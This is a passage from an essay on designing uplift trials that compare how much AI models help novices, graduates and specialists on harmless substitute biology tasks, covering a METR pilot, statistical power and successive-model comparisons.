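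*Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes avoiding this problem by comparing users of the current generation of AI with users of the next. METR used this design in a November 2026 pilot comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Fable 5. Everyone had the same task, so participants could not avoid tasks for which they wanted better AI. METR counted eight hours of active human time, which is also a clearer measure when AI agents run in the background.

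Participants in METR's pilot had to make a program run faster, so each had a result to compare at any point. METR therefore did not have to leave out people who failed to finish, whereas RAND's comparison of completion times excluded them. The pilot did not compare skill levels, but researchers could do so by recruiting novices and experts and randomly assigning the two models within each group.

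A trial that compares a new model with an old one measures only the gain from the upgrade. It might show that experts gain more than novices from the new model, even if novices gained far more from the old one. Such trials can also miss gains that build up over several upgrades. If each of five successive models raised novices' success rate by 4 points, a series of small trials might show no significant gain at any step, even though the rate rose by 20 points in total. Developers therefore need to keep an old model as a fixed comparison, or occasionally run a trial with a group that has no AI.

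### A design for the novice-expert question

A trial of computer-based biology tasks could combine most of these improvements. Researchers would recruit 120 people with a basic scientific background, 120 with some graduate training and 60 specialists. They would use a pretest of harmless questions on the relevant subject to place each person in one of these groups. Everyone would then get two days of training with the AI tools and take a graded test of their skill at using them.

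The researchers would prepare 40 harmless substitutes for the steps that matter in misuse, such as planning a procedure for a safe virus or working out why an experiment failed. These tasks would range from ones most novices can do to ones most specialists fail. Each person would do ten of them, chosen at random, at a supervised site. They would do five with AI and the internet and five with only the internet, in random order. The AI would be one fixed version of a leading model with its safety filters off. Graders who didn't know which answers involved AI would judge whether each answer would work and count its correct steps.

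Before collecting data, the researchers would commit to a main test: the specialists' average gain minus the novices', in percentage points. Assume again that about 40% of attempts succeed and that individual gains have a standard deviation of 20 points. Assume also that the difference between the groups' gains varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error would then be about 6 points, giving the trial 80% power to detect a difference of about 18 points. Detecting 13 points would take about twice as many novices and specialists. Even if the trial found no significant difference, its 95% confidence interval would extend only about 12 points either side of the estimate.

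The graduates would also let researchers test whether people in the middle gain most. The trial could detect this pattern if the graduates' gain was about 14 points higher than the average of the other two groups' gains. Researchers would analyse how gain varies with the continuous pretest score and the AI-skill score, and publish each group's success rate with and without AI.

The researchers should also run the model alone on all 40 tasks. If it did as well alone as specialists did with it, the specialists' knowledge would add nothing on these tasks, and the remaining question would be whether novices can get the same results from it. With newer models, they could reuse the design and replace tasks that had become too easy.

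Because the trial would not measure work at the bench, researchers could add a smaller study in which some of the same participants carry out a few of the procedures with harmless materials, again with and without AI. If the specialists refused to give up AI, the researchers could give the specialists, graduates and novices the same older model for the comparison tasks.
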